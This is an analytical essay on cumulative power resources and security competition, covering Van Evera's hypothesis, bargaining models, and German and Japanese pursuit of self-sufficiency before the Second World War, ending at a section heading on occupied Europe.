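# Cumulative Power Resources and the Intensity of Security Competition

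## What makes a power resource cumulative

In international relations, a power resource is cumulative when having it helps a state protect what it has or acquire more. Captured steelworks are a typical example, because they can supply steel for the tanks used to capture more steelworks. The idea belongs to realism, which explains world politics mainly by states' power and their pursuit of it. The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera stated the idea most fully in *Causes of War* (1999), as one of five hypotheses about war. He proposed that war is more likely when control of some resources enables a state to protect or acquire others. Most of his examples come from an age when states gained industry, farmland and oil by conquest. The question now is whether artificial intelligence (AI) is also cumulative, since a state can build it at home and it may help the state grow richer and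 build better AI.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

The argument starts from anarchy, which here means only that no government stands above the states. No authority can make a state keep its promises or guarantee it food and fuel in wartime. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) shows how this can produce rivalry even among states that would all prefer to leave things as they are. In what is called the security dilemma, many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, and those others respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also cut Germany off from its colonies and trade, whatever British ministers intended. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw a threat of invasion, and added that no British naval victory could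 bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but thought the British overlooked how exposed German trade already was.

How severe the dilemma is for a state depends largely on what it would lose if it trusted a rival and the rival cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, surrounded by sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. Cumulative resources make misplaced trust more dangerous, because a state that loses one province this way is then more likely to lose another.

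Cumulative resources also help explain why a state that only wants safety may expand. Jervis noted that countries that cannot feed and fuel themselves have a reason to seize supplies abroad, and that buffer zones soon need buffers of their own. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting "further and further away from India".

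### From New Haven to world politics

Van Evera took the concept from the study of power inside a single society. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl asked who ran the city of New Haven, Connecticut, and whether people who were better off in one political resource, such as money, were better off in the others too. Inequalities are cumulative if they are, and dispersed if different people lead in different resources. Until about 1840, a small patrician elite in New Haven had the best education, the most wealth, the highest standing and the public offices. Industrialists then took the wealth and many of the offices, leaving the patricians their schooling and social position. Later, politicians from immigrant, working-class families used their one great asset, popularity with voters, to win office, which gave them control of city jobs. Much inequality remained, but no single group still held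 all the resources.

Van Evera drew on other examples from Dahl in which having one resource helps a person gain another. Where voters cast their ballots openly, a landlord can threaten to evict tenants who vote against the landlord's wishes. Owning land therefore brings political power, which the landlord can use to protect the land. A secret ballot weakens this connection, while a literacy test for voters creates a new one between schooling and power. The stronger such connections are, the harder people fight over each resource, because whoever wins it has an advantage in the contest for the rest.

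The concept changes slightly when it is applied to states instead of citizens. Dahl's test in New Haven is whether the same people hold several advantages. The rich might also be the educated because they inherited both advantages, without either having caused the other. Van Evera requires a causal link. A state that ranks first in wealth, weapons and science has cumulative advantages in Dahl's sense, but in Van Evera's sense only if at least one of these helps it gain or keep another.

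### What a conqueror gains

How cumulative a resource is depends on its usefulness for acquiring or protecting other resources and on its extraction cost, which is what the holder must spend on policing, administering and running the resource in order to use it. Cumulativity is positive if usefulness exceeds cost, zero if the two are equal, and negative if cost is larger, in which case the resource drains its holder's strength. In Van Evera's examples, Germany's arms industry is more useful for winning other resources than Cuba's surplus tobacco, and a conqueror would need fewer police to pump Kuwaiti oil than to collect Vietnam's surplus crops.

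Conquered factories also usually yield less power to their new owner than to the old one, because workers who produced willingly for their own government may go slow or join a resistance movement. Van Evera calls this difference the transfer discount. It is large when the population has the will and the means to resist, when the conqueror polices badly, and when production depends heavily on local cooperation. Occasionally, a territory yields more to a new owner. Van Evera suggested that Kashmir, with its Muslim majority, might cost Pakistan less to administer than it costs India.

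Suppose a province gives its owner 100 units of power but would give a conqueror only 60, a transfer discount of 40. If policing the province uses up 25 of those units, the conqueror nets 35, while the victim loses the full 100. Suppose also that the province is in a world of three states that begin with 500 units each, and that the amount used for policing can vary.

| Policing cost | Conqueror's net gain | Conqueror afterwards | Victim afterwards | Bystander |
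|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +35 | 535 | 400 | 500 |
| 60 | 0 | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| 80 | −20 | 480 | 400 | 500 |

With a policing cost of 80, the province is a net loss to the conqueror. The conqueror still gains power relative to its victim, because the seizure weakens the victim more, but it loses power relative to the bystander. A resource can therefore be worth seizing when there are only two states but not when there are others, particularly if the seizure drives the bystander into an alliance with the victim, which would give the alliance 900 units against the conqueror's 480.

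How cumulative a resource is can change over time. Timber and pitch were cumulative in the age of sail but lost their importance when steam arrived, and states then competed for coal and coaling stations. Uranium ore became cumulative only with the atomic bomb. Farmland has become less cumulative because nationalism made the people living on it expensive to police.

### From cumulative resources to conflict

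States would compete harder over a resource that helps the winner in later disputes. Consider two evenly matched states that expect two disputes, each over a prize worth 100. If the first prize has no bearing on the second dispute, winning the first is worth 100. If the winner of the first instead has a 70% chance of winning the second, and the loser 30%, winning the first is worth 140, because the 40-point difference in the chance of winning the second prize adds 40. A longer series of disputes would raise the stake further.

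Van Evera argues, without using numbers, that states try harder to expand and resist one another's expansion more fiercely when many resources are cumulative. Even a minor quarrel can then set off a general war, because so much is at stake. A state can be more relaxed when resources are noncumulative, because losing one quarrel does not hurt its chances in the next. States also destroy cumulative resources they cannot hold. In the example above, a retreating army loses the province's 100 units whether or not it burns the factories, but burning them denies the enemy a net gain of 35. Van Evera sees this reasoning in scorched-earth retreats and in the Allied bombing of German and Japanese industry, both of which made war more violent.

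A resource can affect a nation's survival through a very long chain of events. During the Cold War, American planners worried about Soviet bases in the Caribbean mainly because the bases might let the Soviet Union stop reinforcements on their way to Europe. That could help it take Western Europe, whose resources could then help it expand towards North America. Peace also depends on where resources are. It is most fragile when highly cumulative resources lie exposed near a frontier, where a small advance can capture them, and safest when no attacker can reach them, as with American missile submarines during the Cold War.

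Van Evera ranks industrial capacity as by far the most cumulative resource of modern times, and his main evidence is the output that Nazi Germany drew from occupied Europe. The American diplomat George Kennan counted only five regions capable of producing modern military power in quantity: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley with its surroundings, the Soviet Union and Japan. Raw materials are cumulative if losing them would cut the output of war material. Military bases and strategic depth are also cumulative if a state could not replace them cheaply. Gold and silver coin was cumulative in the eighteenth century because states used it to pay mercenary armies.

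The mechanism is clearer than the amount of war it explains. Van Evera ran historical case studies on three of the five hypotheses, those about first-move advantages, shifts in power and easy conquest, but not on the one about cumulative resources. He supports that hypothesis with examples in which war did occur, among them German and Japanese expansion in the 1930s. These are good evidence that leaders have reasoned this way, but they provide little evidence of how often resources were just as cumulative and nobody fought.

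### Easy conquest and sudden shifts in power

Cumulativity differs from ease of conquest. In an article distilled from the book, Van Evera proposed measuring ease of conquest by the chance that a determined aggressor could subjugate a state with comparable resources. Cumulativity concerns how much a conquest then adds to the conqueror's power. An army might overrun an empty desert in a week and be no stronger for it, or fail to take an industrial region that would double its power. Power can also shift suddenly without conquest. When one state industrialises faster than its neighbour, the neighbour may see a window in which to fight before its position gets worse, and a war begun for that reason is called preventive.

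The three conditions reinforce one another. If conquest is difficult, a state with more resources cannot use them to seize much, so resources are less cumulative. If conquest is easy, even a slight advantage may grow into large gains, and states fear even a slight decline because a rival could exploit it. Cumulative resources also produce shifts in power, because each capture changes the balance before the next contest starts. A state that expects to lose an important province therefore has a motive to fight early.

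James Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, worked through the mathematics. Two states divide a territory in successive rounds. One proposes a division, the other accepts it or goes to war, and the shares they hold after one round set their chances of winning a war in the next. In one version of the model a state with share *x* wins with probability

*p(x)* = ½(1 − *b*) + *bx*

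so long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The number *b* expresses how strongly extra territory improves the odds. Fearon describes a *b* above 1 as "offense dominance", but since it measures the military return on a gain, it captures much of what Van Evera means by cumulativity.

There is one division at which neither state has reason to move. If the responding state is indifferent to risk, the proposer's share at that point is

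*x*\* = ½ + *c*(1 − *δ*)/(1 − *b*)

where *c* is the responder's cost of war and *δ* the weight that both states put on the next round compared with this one. Take *δ* as 0.9 and let war cost the responder half of what the whole territory yields in a round. With *b* at 0.5, the resting point is 60%, and the states drift towards it from almost any start: a proposer that begins with 80% has to make concession after concession. With *b* at 2, the resting point is 45% and it is unstable. A proposer that begins with 55% holds about 70% after eighteen rounds and goes on to absorb its neighbour. A small early lead has decided everything.

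Yet neither case leads to war. As long as the territory can be divided finely and each slice changes the odds of winning only a little, the stronger state does best by demanding the most its rival would give up without fighting. War can break out when a small gain in territory sharply increases military power, as gaining the far bank of a river might. The stronger state cannot commit to making no further demands once it is across, so the weaker one may prefer to fight first. The possibility of peaceful concessions is a serious objection to any simple rule that more cumulativity means more war, since a state can also be eliminated through a series of them. However, the model's assumptions favor peace. Each side knows the other's strength exactly, and neither has to decide how much of its wealth to spend on arms, although much of the competition would appear in those decisions.

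Robert Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism lies behind preventive war, pre-emptive attack and disputes over prizes that alter future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference of 1938. The problem in each case is that a state will have no reason to keep its promises once it is stronger.

### Overstated in belief, declining in fact

Governments act on how cumulative they believe resources to be, and Van Evera concludes that they have overstated it more often than not. His clearest case is American policy in the Third World during the Cold War. President Eisenhower argued that Indochina's tin and tungsten made it a crucial prize, and domino theorists held that the capture of one poor country would lead to the capture of the next. In 1950 the strategy paper NSC 68 warned that "any substantial further extension" of Soviet control might leave no coalition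 strong enough to resist. Van Evera reads later scholarship as showing that Third World resources were far less cumulative than these arguments implied. Kennan was sceptical at the time because he thought distant peoples were hard to keep obedient. Van Evera thinks, however, that those who considered the industrial regions of the mid-twentieth century cumulative were right.

Van Evera reached his verdict by weighing cases, without systematically counting beliefs against outcomes, and he calls the answers uncertain. Scholars had barely studied the matter, and the first work on the cumulativity of industrial regions, Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?*, had appeared only in 1996. Van Evera also offers four explanations for why states see the structure of power as more dangerous than it is, which he leaves to another book to develop. First, armed services protect their budgets and independence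 by encouraging the belief that empires are valuable and conquest is easy. Second, national myths taught in schools blind people to their own part in provoking others. Third, people who criticize official ideas tend to suffer for it, so the ideas go unexamined. Fourth, governments often keep their strategy vague, which spares them criticism but also stops anyone from finding the mistakes.

Real cumulativity, meanwhile, has fallen, and Van Evera lists seven developments that have reduced it. Two of them, the growth of nationalism and the spread of small arms and land mines, have made conquered land harder to police. Two others have increased the transfer discount. Knowledge-based industry needs computers, scientific journals and foreign contacts, but an occupier must withhold these to prevent organised resistance, and doing so wrecks the economy. High-technology warfare needs soldiers who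 show initiative, which conscripts from a conquered nation will not show for the conqueror.

Other developments have made additional resources less useful. Nuclear weapons let a state with modest means annihilate an attacker, and flexible modern economies can find substitutes when an enemy cuts off a supply, which weakens the old argument that safety requires a wide empire. Modern communications also help an aggressor's likely victims combine against it, as Rome's victims failed to do.

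Two trends, however, make some power resources more cumulative. People are moving to cities, where populations are easier to police than in rural areas. And where both sides have nuclear arsenals, the outcomes of disputes depend on resolve, so a reputation for carrying out threats becomes more cumulative than before. Van Evera doubts that this gives states much reason to fight, because most studies find that using force does little for a state's credibility.

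### Leads that grow at home

Much of this decline concerns the difficulty of using other people's resources. A state that builds up a resource on its own territory has no hostile population to police and faces no transfer discount, and it can keep improving the knowledge-based industry that an occupier would ruin. Van Evera's definition covers this case because it depends on possession, however the state acquired the resource. But the definition provides no way to tell whether a home-grown advantage will produce further gains, which requires looking at how a lead develops over time.

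Let two states start with 100 and 80 units of some capability, a gap of 20 and a ratio of 1.25. Ten years later their positions depend on their growth rates:

| Kind of lead | Annual growth, leader and follower | Levels after ten years | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% and 10% | 259 and 207 | 52 | 1.25 |
| Compounding | 12% and 10% | 311 and 207 | 103 | 1.50 |
| Fading | 10% and 12% | 259 and 248 | 11 | 1.04 |

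The steady lead misleads people because the gap on a chart more than doubles, even though the leader is no stronger relative to the follower than at the start. In the fading case, the follower overtakes the leader during the thirteenth year.

Measuring a lead in months or years can mislead, because the same time lag means a larger ratio between the two states when growth is faster. If the leader has 1.25 times the follower's level and both grow at 10% a year, the follower is about 2.3 years behind. If both speed up to 20% and the lag stays the same, the ratio rises to about 1.53. Self-accelerating research could have this effect.

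A lead is cumulative in the strong sense only if the ratio of the leader's resources to its rivals' grows and the leader can also turn its lead into control over other resources, for instance by arming better or by dominating a supply that others need. A country whose film industry outgrew every other would have a compounding lead but hardly any more power. The source of the faster growth also matters. The advantage sustains itself if the leader grows at 12% because it uses its lead to fund better research, but if the cause is a temporary boom in its workforce, the ratio will stop rising when the boom ends.

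Fearon's model is only a partial guide here, because in it every gain for one state is a loss for the other. Growth at home takes nothing directly from a rival, so the rival has to respond differently. It can garrison a threatened province, but to counter a neighbour's growing laboratories and factories it has to grow faster itself, copy what the leader has done, or find a way to slow the leader down.

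## Germany and Japan seek self-sufficiency, 1918–1941

In the 1930s Germany and Japan, whose economies were smaller than their rivals', tried to conquer what they lacked rather than grow faster than those rivals. Both governments wanted autarky, or self-sufficiency in food, fuel, raw materials and industry. According to Van Evera, each believed that an enemy blockade could strangle its economy and that a wider empire would protect it. They saw food and oil as cumulative mainly for defense, because a state that ran out of either in wartime would soon lose everything else.

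### Two German answers to dependence

During the First World War a British blockade cut Germany off from overseas food and raw materials, and many civilians went hungry. Germans disagreed about what to do next. *The Wages of Destruction*, Adam Tooze's history of the Nazi economy (2006), contrasts two politicians who campaigned against each other in Bavaria in 1928: Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister, and Adolf Hitler, then the leader of a fringe party.

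Stresemann had once wanted territory too. During the First World War he called for Germany to annex Belgium, the French coast as far as Calais, Morocco and large areas in the east, because he believed that no economy with fewer than 150 million secure customers could match American mass production. The defeat of 1918 shook his faith in military force, and he turned to trade and finance. In the late 1920s foreigners lent Germany so much that it could pay reparations to Britain and France without earning a trade surplus. The loans also gave Americans a stake in German prosperity. By 1928 the American central banker Benjamin Strong was pushing to renegotiate the reparations, because a German crisis could have brought down some of America's largest banks.

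Hitler thought this strategy would end in another defeat. If Germany lived by exporting, it would compete with Britain and again face an overpowering alliance like that of 1914, which he blamed on a Jewish conspiracy. He thought Britain could rely on free trade only because it had already conquered an empire. In a 1928 manuscript, now known as his "Second Book", he attributed America's industrial lead to its abundant land, raw materials and purchasing power. American carmakers could count on such large sales at home, he argued, that they could use methods that would have been unprofitable in Europe. In this argument, territory is cumulative even in peacetime, because a large country has a large market, which makes mass production possible. Hitler expected force to eventually settle the contest for world markets. He wanted Germany to take land in eastern Europe, which he called *Lebensraum*,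 or living space.

Stresemann and Hitler both started from Germany's dependence on imports, so dependence alone cannot explain why Germany chose conquest. Stresemann had relied on trade, and from 1929 that policy became much harder to defend. He died that October, American lending largely stopped, the United States raised its tariffs in 1930, and Britain began to favour trade within its own empire in 1932. Hitler came to power in January 1933.

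### The Four Year Plan

Rearmament made the shortages worse. Military spending rose from 1% of national output in 1933 to 10% in 1935 and 20% in 1938, according to Times Higher Education's *Hitler's American dream*, a review of Tooze's book. Arms factories needed imported materials, people who had found work again ate more, and Germany did not earn enough foreign currency to pay for all its imports. Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, began subsidising exports in 1934, but the currency shortage persisted. In 1936 Hitler could have steadied the economy by exporting more. He chose instead to keep building a war economy at the expense of the civilian one, according to another review of the book, The New York Sun's *On the Eve Of Destruction*.

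In August 1936 Hitler set out his reasons for seeking self-sufficiency in a secret memorandum, published as *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky* (1936). It became the basis of the Four Year Plan. Germany could not feed itself, he wrote, and its farms could hardly produce more. Money would not solve the problem, he argued, because Germany had owned large assets abroad in the last war and still could not turn them into enough fuel, rubber, copper or tin. Stockpiles would not solve it either, since no state could store enough raw material for a war longer than about a year. He concluded that Germany had to produce what it could at home, whatever the cost. It should smelt German ore containing 26% iron even though Swedish ore contained 45%, and make synthetic rubber even if that made tyres more expensive.

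Hitler complained that the country had wasted nearly four years. He said it was producing 700,000 or 800,000 tons of petroleum a year when it could have produced 3 million, and a few thousand tons of rubber when it could have produced 70,000 or 80,000. Iron ore output had risen from 2.5 million tons to 7 million, but he thought 20 or 25 million possible. He meant these figures to shame officials and industrialists, and they probably overstate what German industry could have done. Even so, they show how far Germany was from supplying itself. Hitler wanted the fuel programme finished within 18 months, and the army and the economy ready for war within four years.

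Hitler wrote that production at home would bring temporary relief, and that the lasting solution was to extend the nation's living space or its sources of food and raw materials. He did not expect the Four Year Plan to make Germany self-sufficient within its existing borders. Germany was to rely on synthetic fuel and costly domestic ore during the war in which it would seize better supplies.

### The Hossbach conference

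On 5 November 1937 Hitler met his war minister, his foreign minister and the heads of the army, navy and air force in Berlin. Wright and Stafford explain in *A Blueprint for World War?* that the armed services had pressed for the meeting because a steel shortage was holding up rearmament, but Hitler used it to talk about foreign policy. His adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, wrote up the discussion five days later, and his *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937) is the fullest record of how Hitler connected resources with war.

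Hitler considered and rejected two peaceful ways to meet Germany's needs, autarky and trade. He thought autarky was possible for coal, iron and light metals but not for copper or tin, and he flatly ruled it out for food. The soil was showing signs of exhaustion, he argued, the population was growing by 560,000 a year, and a bad harvest could use up catastrophic amounts of foreign currency. He rejected trade because Britain dominated the sea routes that carried Germany's imports, there was no guarantee that other countries would honour commercial treaties, and countries that used to export food were industrialising. He concluded that Germany needed more farmland, which it should seek in Europe rather than in colonies and could get only by force.

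Hitler also believed that time was short. According to figures that Van Evera took from the historian Paul Kennedy, Germany spent half as much on its military as Britain and France combined in 1933, but about twice as much in 1937 and 1938. Britain was already responding, and between 1933 and 1938 it nearly tripled the share of national income it spent on defence. Hitler told the meeting that Germany's relative strength would decline once the rest of the world had rearmed, and that Germany's new weapons would become obsolete. He was determined to act by 1943–45 at the latest, and sooner if France was paralysed by civil war or at war with another country.

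Hitler's first targets were Austria and Czechoslovakia. He estimated that annexing them would provide food for 5 or 6 million people, if Germany could force 3 million of their inhabitants to leave. It would also shorten Germany's frontiers, free troops for other purposes and allow it to raise about 12 new divisions. Hitler considered both sides of cumulativity, counting what the land would contribute to the next campaign and planning expulsions to make it easier to hold and feed. The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the army commander, Werner von Fritsch, objected that Germany must not end up fighting Britain and France. Hitler expected Britain, and probably France, to abandon Czechoslovakia.

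Expansion strengthened Germany's army at first. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the Czech borderlands that October and most of the remaining Czech lands in March 1939. Captured Czech vehicles then equipped three of the ten armoured divisions that led the attack on France in 1940.

### From the Ruhr to the Caucasus

Each success brought new dangers, which Hitler gave as reasons for attacking again. Britain and France rearmed faster and promised to defend Poland. On the eve of war in 1939, Hitler told his generals that Germany's favourable circumstances would be gone in two or three years. That October, he said that losing the Ruhr, the industrial region near Germany's western border, would bring down the war economy. Van Evera counts this fear among Hitler's reasons for striking west in 1940.

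Hitler had had Ukraine in mind throughout, and in August 1939 he said he needed it so that nobody could starve Germany out again. Yet in the same month he signed a pact with the Soviet Union, which supplied Germany with raw materials while it fought in the west. By early 1941 Germany depended on these deliveries, and Hitler had to choose between continuing to buy from Stalin and seizing the sources. He attacked in June, partly to protect the Romanian oil fields that supplied Germany and to gain more oil in the Caucasus. The search for security had taken Germany from the Ruhr to the edge of Asia, much as Balfour had seen the area Britain guarded to protect India keep expanding.

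The economist Robert Gordon's review of Tooze, *Did Economics Cause World War II?* (2008), argues that more farmland would not have solved the problem Hitler described. Germany had 2.1 hectares of farmland per farm worker, compared with 2.8 in France, 3.8 in Britain and 12.8 in the United States. But Poland had only 1.8, and Ukraine was also poor and crowded, so adding such regions would have lowered Germany's average. Land in the east could raise it only if Germany removed the people who farmed there. German officials drew up a plan, *Generalplan Ost*, that would have driven out as many as 45 million people, most of whom would probably have died. Gordon thought Germany had too many farm workers rather than too little land, and that a simpler remedy was for some of them to take city jobs, which were plentiful after 1936. Germany would still have imported part of its food and so remained vulnerable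 to a blockade, but the availability of this remedy weakens the claim that prosperity required conquest.

### Japan's total-war officers

Japan also depended on imported raw materials, and some of its army officers studied Germany's defeat closely. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces Japanese expansion to officers who concluded that the next great war would be a long contest between whole economies, and that Japan would lose it unless it controlled its own coal, iron and oil. One of them, Ishiwara Kanji, helped plan the seizure of Manchuria in 1931, which the army carried out without the government's approval. Manchuria provided farmland, coal and iron, but nobody had yet found oil there.

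In 1936 the army's programme became national policy. It called for a firm position on the Asian mainland, expansion into southeast Asia for bases and raw materials, and investment in war industries. In *Japan's Decision for War*, written for the US Army, Louis Morton saw oil as both the main problem for the officers preparing for war and the reason Japan was moving towards it. Britain, the Netherlands and the United States controlled the supply, and Japan could not do without them even by rationing oil and using substitutes.

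Fighting broke out near Beijing in July 1937 and grew into a full-scale war with China, which Japan's commanders had neither expected nor wanted. Ishiwara, by then on the general staff, opposed widening it because he wanted to save Japan's strength for a possible war with the Soviet Union, but he lost the argument. Between 1936 and 1941 the army grew from 20 divisions to 50 and from 50 air squadrons to 150, and the fighting in China used up oil that Japan could not replace. Japanese industry did get coal and iron from the mainland, but if the aim was to prepare for war against a great power, conquering China probably used up more than it supplied, which would make China the kind of resource that Van Evera calls negative-cumulative. The war also set Japan against the United States, which insisted that Japanese troops leave China altogether.

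### The embargo

When Germany overran France and the Netherlands in 1940, it left French Indochina and the oil-rich Dutch East Indies almost undefended. In July the Japanese army proposed ending Japan's dependence on Britain and the United States by creating a self-sufficient economic sphere. Japan began moving into Indochina and in September signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy. It hoped the pact would deter the Americans from interfering but, as Morton notes, the pact had the opposite effect.

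Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, which gave them bases within reach of Singapore, the Philippines and the East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt had just offered Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if everyone would treat the territory as neutral. When nothing came of the offer, he froze Japanese assets in the United States, against the advice of his chief of naval operations. The British and the Dutch supported him, and Japan could no longer buy oil from any of the three. The reaction surprised Japan's leaders. The navy chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, and the head of the economic planning board warned that Japan would collapse within two years because of the blockade.

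Roosevelt had meant the freeze as a warning. In Tokyo it confirmed what the total-war officers had said for twenty years, that foreigners could cut off Japan's supplies whenever they liked. Japan had moved south because it feared an embargo, but the move led to one, which made the oil of the East Indies seem even more necessary.

Japan's military build-up produced a similar spiral. Japan secretly began expanding its navy in 1937, and the United States responded in earnest after the fall of France in 1940 with a much larger building programme. The Japanese army chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, reported in November 1941 that the forces defending Malaya had grown about eightfold since before the war in Europe, and those in the Philippines about fourfold. He used these figures to argue that Japan should attack in early December, because each day of delay would put it at a greater disadvantage.

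### The navy's forecast

The Japanese navy had worked out how fast its position would deteriorate. Its estimates appear in *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, part of a series that former Japanese officers prepared for the American authorities after the war:

| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the American | Japanese navy aircraft built | American aircraft built |
|---|---|---|---|
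| Late 1941 | about 70% | – | – |
| 1942 | – | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | 50% at best | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | more than 100,000 |

The American fleet would grow from about 1.4 times the size of the Japanese fleet to twice its size in 1943 and more than three times in 1944, because the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of ships planned or under construction at the end of 1941 and Japan had less than 320,000. Estimates put American aircraft output at about 12 times Japan's in 1942 and a little over 8 times in 1944, so the ratio would shrink but the annual gap would roughly double. The Japanese navy still expected the balance in the air to worsen faster than the balance at sea, because the Americans could replace their losses seven or eight times as quickly.

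In December 1941, by contrast, Japan would have the advantage. The Americans had scattered their aircraft, and the Japanese navy thought they could use no more than 2,600 at once against its own 3,300. The United States had also moved a quarter of its fleet from the Pacific to the Atlantic that spring.

The forecast gave Japan a reason to fight early if it was going to fight at all, which is the logic of preventive war, but it also gave equally good reasons not to fight. RANE's *Remembering Pearl Harbor* (2014) puts American national output at five times Japan's, and Van Evera puts American industrial power at ten times. An attack was also likely to speed up the decline that Japan's leaders feared. The navy put American shipbuilding capacity at well over three times Japan's, but thought the Americans could build five or six times as many ships if they turned to mass production and converted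 merchant vessels. War was the most likely reason for them to do so.

### Choosing war against a larger economy

Japan's leaders planned to seize southeast Asia, fortify a ring of islands around it, live off its oil and rubber, and hold out until the Americans agreed to a settlement. They did not expect to conquer the United States. The navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, told the government on 1 November that the navy had a very good chance of winning the opening battles. If the war went into a third year, he said, shortages of materials and the weakness of Japanese industry would make it hard to be confident of victory. Three days later Nagano said that Japan had no sure way to force the United States and Britain to submit.

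The alternative was to negotiate, and the deciding issue was China. In October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, urged the army minister, Hideki Tojo, to give way temporarily on withdrawing troops from China to avoid war with the United States. Tojo refused, Konoye resigned, and Tojo replaced him. Tojo doubted that any agreement would last. He had said in September that the Americans would use one to gain strength and then attack. On 12 November he predicted that without oil Japan's ships would stop moving in two years, and that if Japan simply waited it would become "a third-class nation". The government made its final decision for war on 1 December, and Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor six days later.

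Van Evera thinks the sense of a closing window led Japan's leaders to make careless decisions. On 23 October Sugiyama objected that the government could not devote four or five days to further study. A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days. Van Evera finds no sign that the top policy group seriously examined whether Japan could win. Shimada's statement suggests a slightly different reading. The leaders had heard that a long war would probably go badly, and several expected one, but they did not examine their hope that the Americans would settle. They also counted on Germany to win in Europe. Van Evera thinks Japan might never have attacked if they had waited until the spring of 1942, when a German victory looked more doubtful.

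### The American view

American leaders made much the same assumptions about resources. Van Evera notes that they resisted German and Japanese expansion because they feared that the Axis powers could use the industry and raw materials of western Europe and east Asia to threaten the United States. By Gordon's account of Tooze's figures, Congress's first appropriation for Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied Britain with arms, equalled two years of German weapons production. In November 1941 Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, American help in obtaining raw materials from the East Indies and a free hand in China. The secretary of state, Cordell Hull, thought these terms would assure Japan's domination of the Pacific and put the United States in serious danger for decades.

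This left little room for a bargain. The United States could not make Japan secure against a blockade without also strengthening it for any later conflict, and terms that reassured the Americans would have left Japan dependent on them for oil. Some American officers favoured a temporary agreement because it would give them time to complete the defences of the Philippines. Tojo was therefore partly right in his suspicion about how the United States would use an agreement, although nothing suggests that the Americans intended to attack once they were ready.

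Van Evera believes the industrial regions were cumulative, but he leaves open whether a power that controlled Europe and Asia could have drawn enough strength from them to threaten North America.

### Ideology, domestic crisis or pessimism about trade

The belief that power resources are cumulative explains many of the similarities between Germany and Japan. Despite their different political systems and ideologies, both countries sought oil, ore and farmland, feared blockade, and thought they had to act before their rivals finished rearming. But some competing explanations account for things that this belief cannot.

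Nazi racial ideology is the strongest rival explanation in the German case. Hitler told his commanders in 1937 that the aim of policy was to preserve and enlarge the "racial community", and that Germany wanted land, not people. A government interested only in resources would have wanted farmers in Ukraine to keep farming. It would also have had no reason to murder Europe's Jews, and Van Evera notes that these murders did Germany great military and political harm. Ideology explains these policies, and also why Hitler looked east and never considered moving German farm workers into the cities. It explains much less about the order of events. Hitler had hoped to ally with Britain and fight the Soviet Union. Instead he made a pact with the Soviet Union and went to war with Britain, and Van Evera attributes the difference to shifts in the balance of power that Hitler wanted to exploit or feared.

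The British historian Tim Mason looked for the cause inside Germany. He argued that rearmament had overheated the economy, that the regime did not dare to cut workers' living standards, and that by the late 1930s war and plunder offered a way out. The Academic.ru encyclopedia entry *Hossbach Memorandum* lists him among the historians who read the 1937 meeting as an improvised response to economic crisis rather than a step in a master plan. The steel shortage that led to the meeting fits this account, and so does Hitler's remark there that the prospect of a lower standard of living left no choice but to act. According to figures Gordon cites, consumption per head rose by almost a quarter between 1933 and 1939. This may mean that ordinary Germans faced no crisis, which would weaken Mason's account, or that the regime was afraid to cut their living standards, which would support it.

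Mason's argument best explains the timing of the war, since economic pressure in 1939, including a setback in aircraft production, gave Hitler less reason to wait. It explains his aims poorly, because he had written them down in the 1920s, when Germany was not rearming. Hitler also largely caused the economic crisis himself, because he could have chosen exports over arms in 1936.

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the American political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on imports keeps a state peaceful as long as it expects to go on trading, and pushes it towards war when it expects others to cut it off. This refines the idea of cumulative resources, because a state has much less reason to conquer an oil field if it can rely on buying the oil. His theory can explain why dependence led to conciliation in Stresemann's Germany but to war in Japan in 1941, a difference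 that neither ideology nor the mere fact of dependence explains.

The expectation of losing trade explains Japan's aggression better than Germany's. Japan attacked within five months of losing its oil supply, and its leaders referred to oil constantly. Hitler, however, was already pessimistic about trade in the 1920s, before it collapsed, when American money was pouring into Germany and Stresemann's policy seemed to be working. The Depression made his pessimism look reasonable to others and helped him into power, but the pessimism came largely from his ideology, which imagined a Jewish conspiracy behind the British navy and the banks.

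None of the explanations based on resources or trade accounts well for Tojo's refusal to leave China. The war there was consuming oil that Japan needed, and a withdrawal might have reopened the American supply. An officer concerned only with self-sufficiency should at least have been tempted to withdraw. Nationalism, the army's standing in Japanese politics and the lives it had already lost in China seem more likely reasons. By the autumn of 1941 the army was asking for a war to secure the resources of southeast Asia, partly so that it could keep fighting in China.

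## Occupied Europe, 1940–1944: how much power conquered industry yielded

Unlike Japan's war in China, which probably used up more than it supplied, Germany's conquests in western Europe produced a net gain. Between April and June 1940 Germany overran Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France, whose combined economies had been nearly as large as its own, and it drew heavily on them for the next four years. Each conquest helped Germany make the next, but only for a few steps. Captured Czech vehicles helped defeat France, and French money helped pay for the invasion of the Soviet Union, but the occupied Soviet lands yielded very little.

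### Why people worked for the occupier

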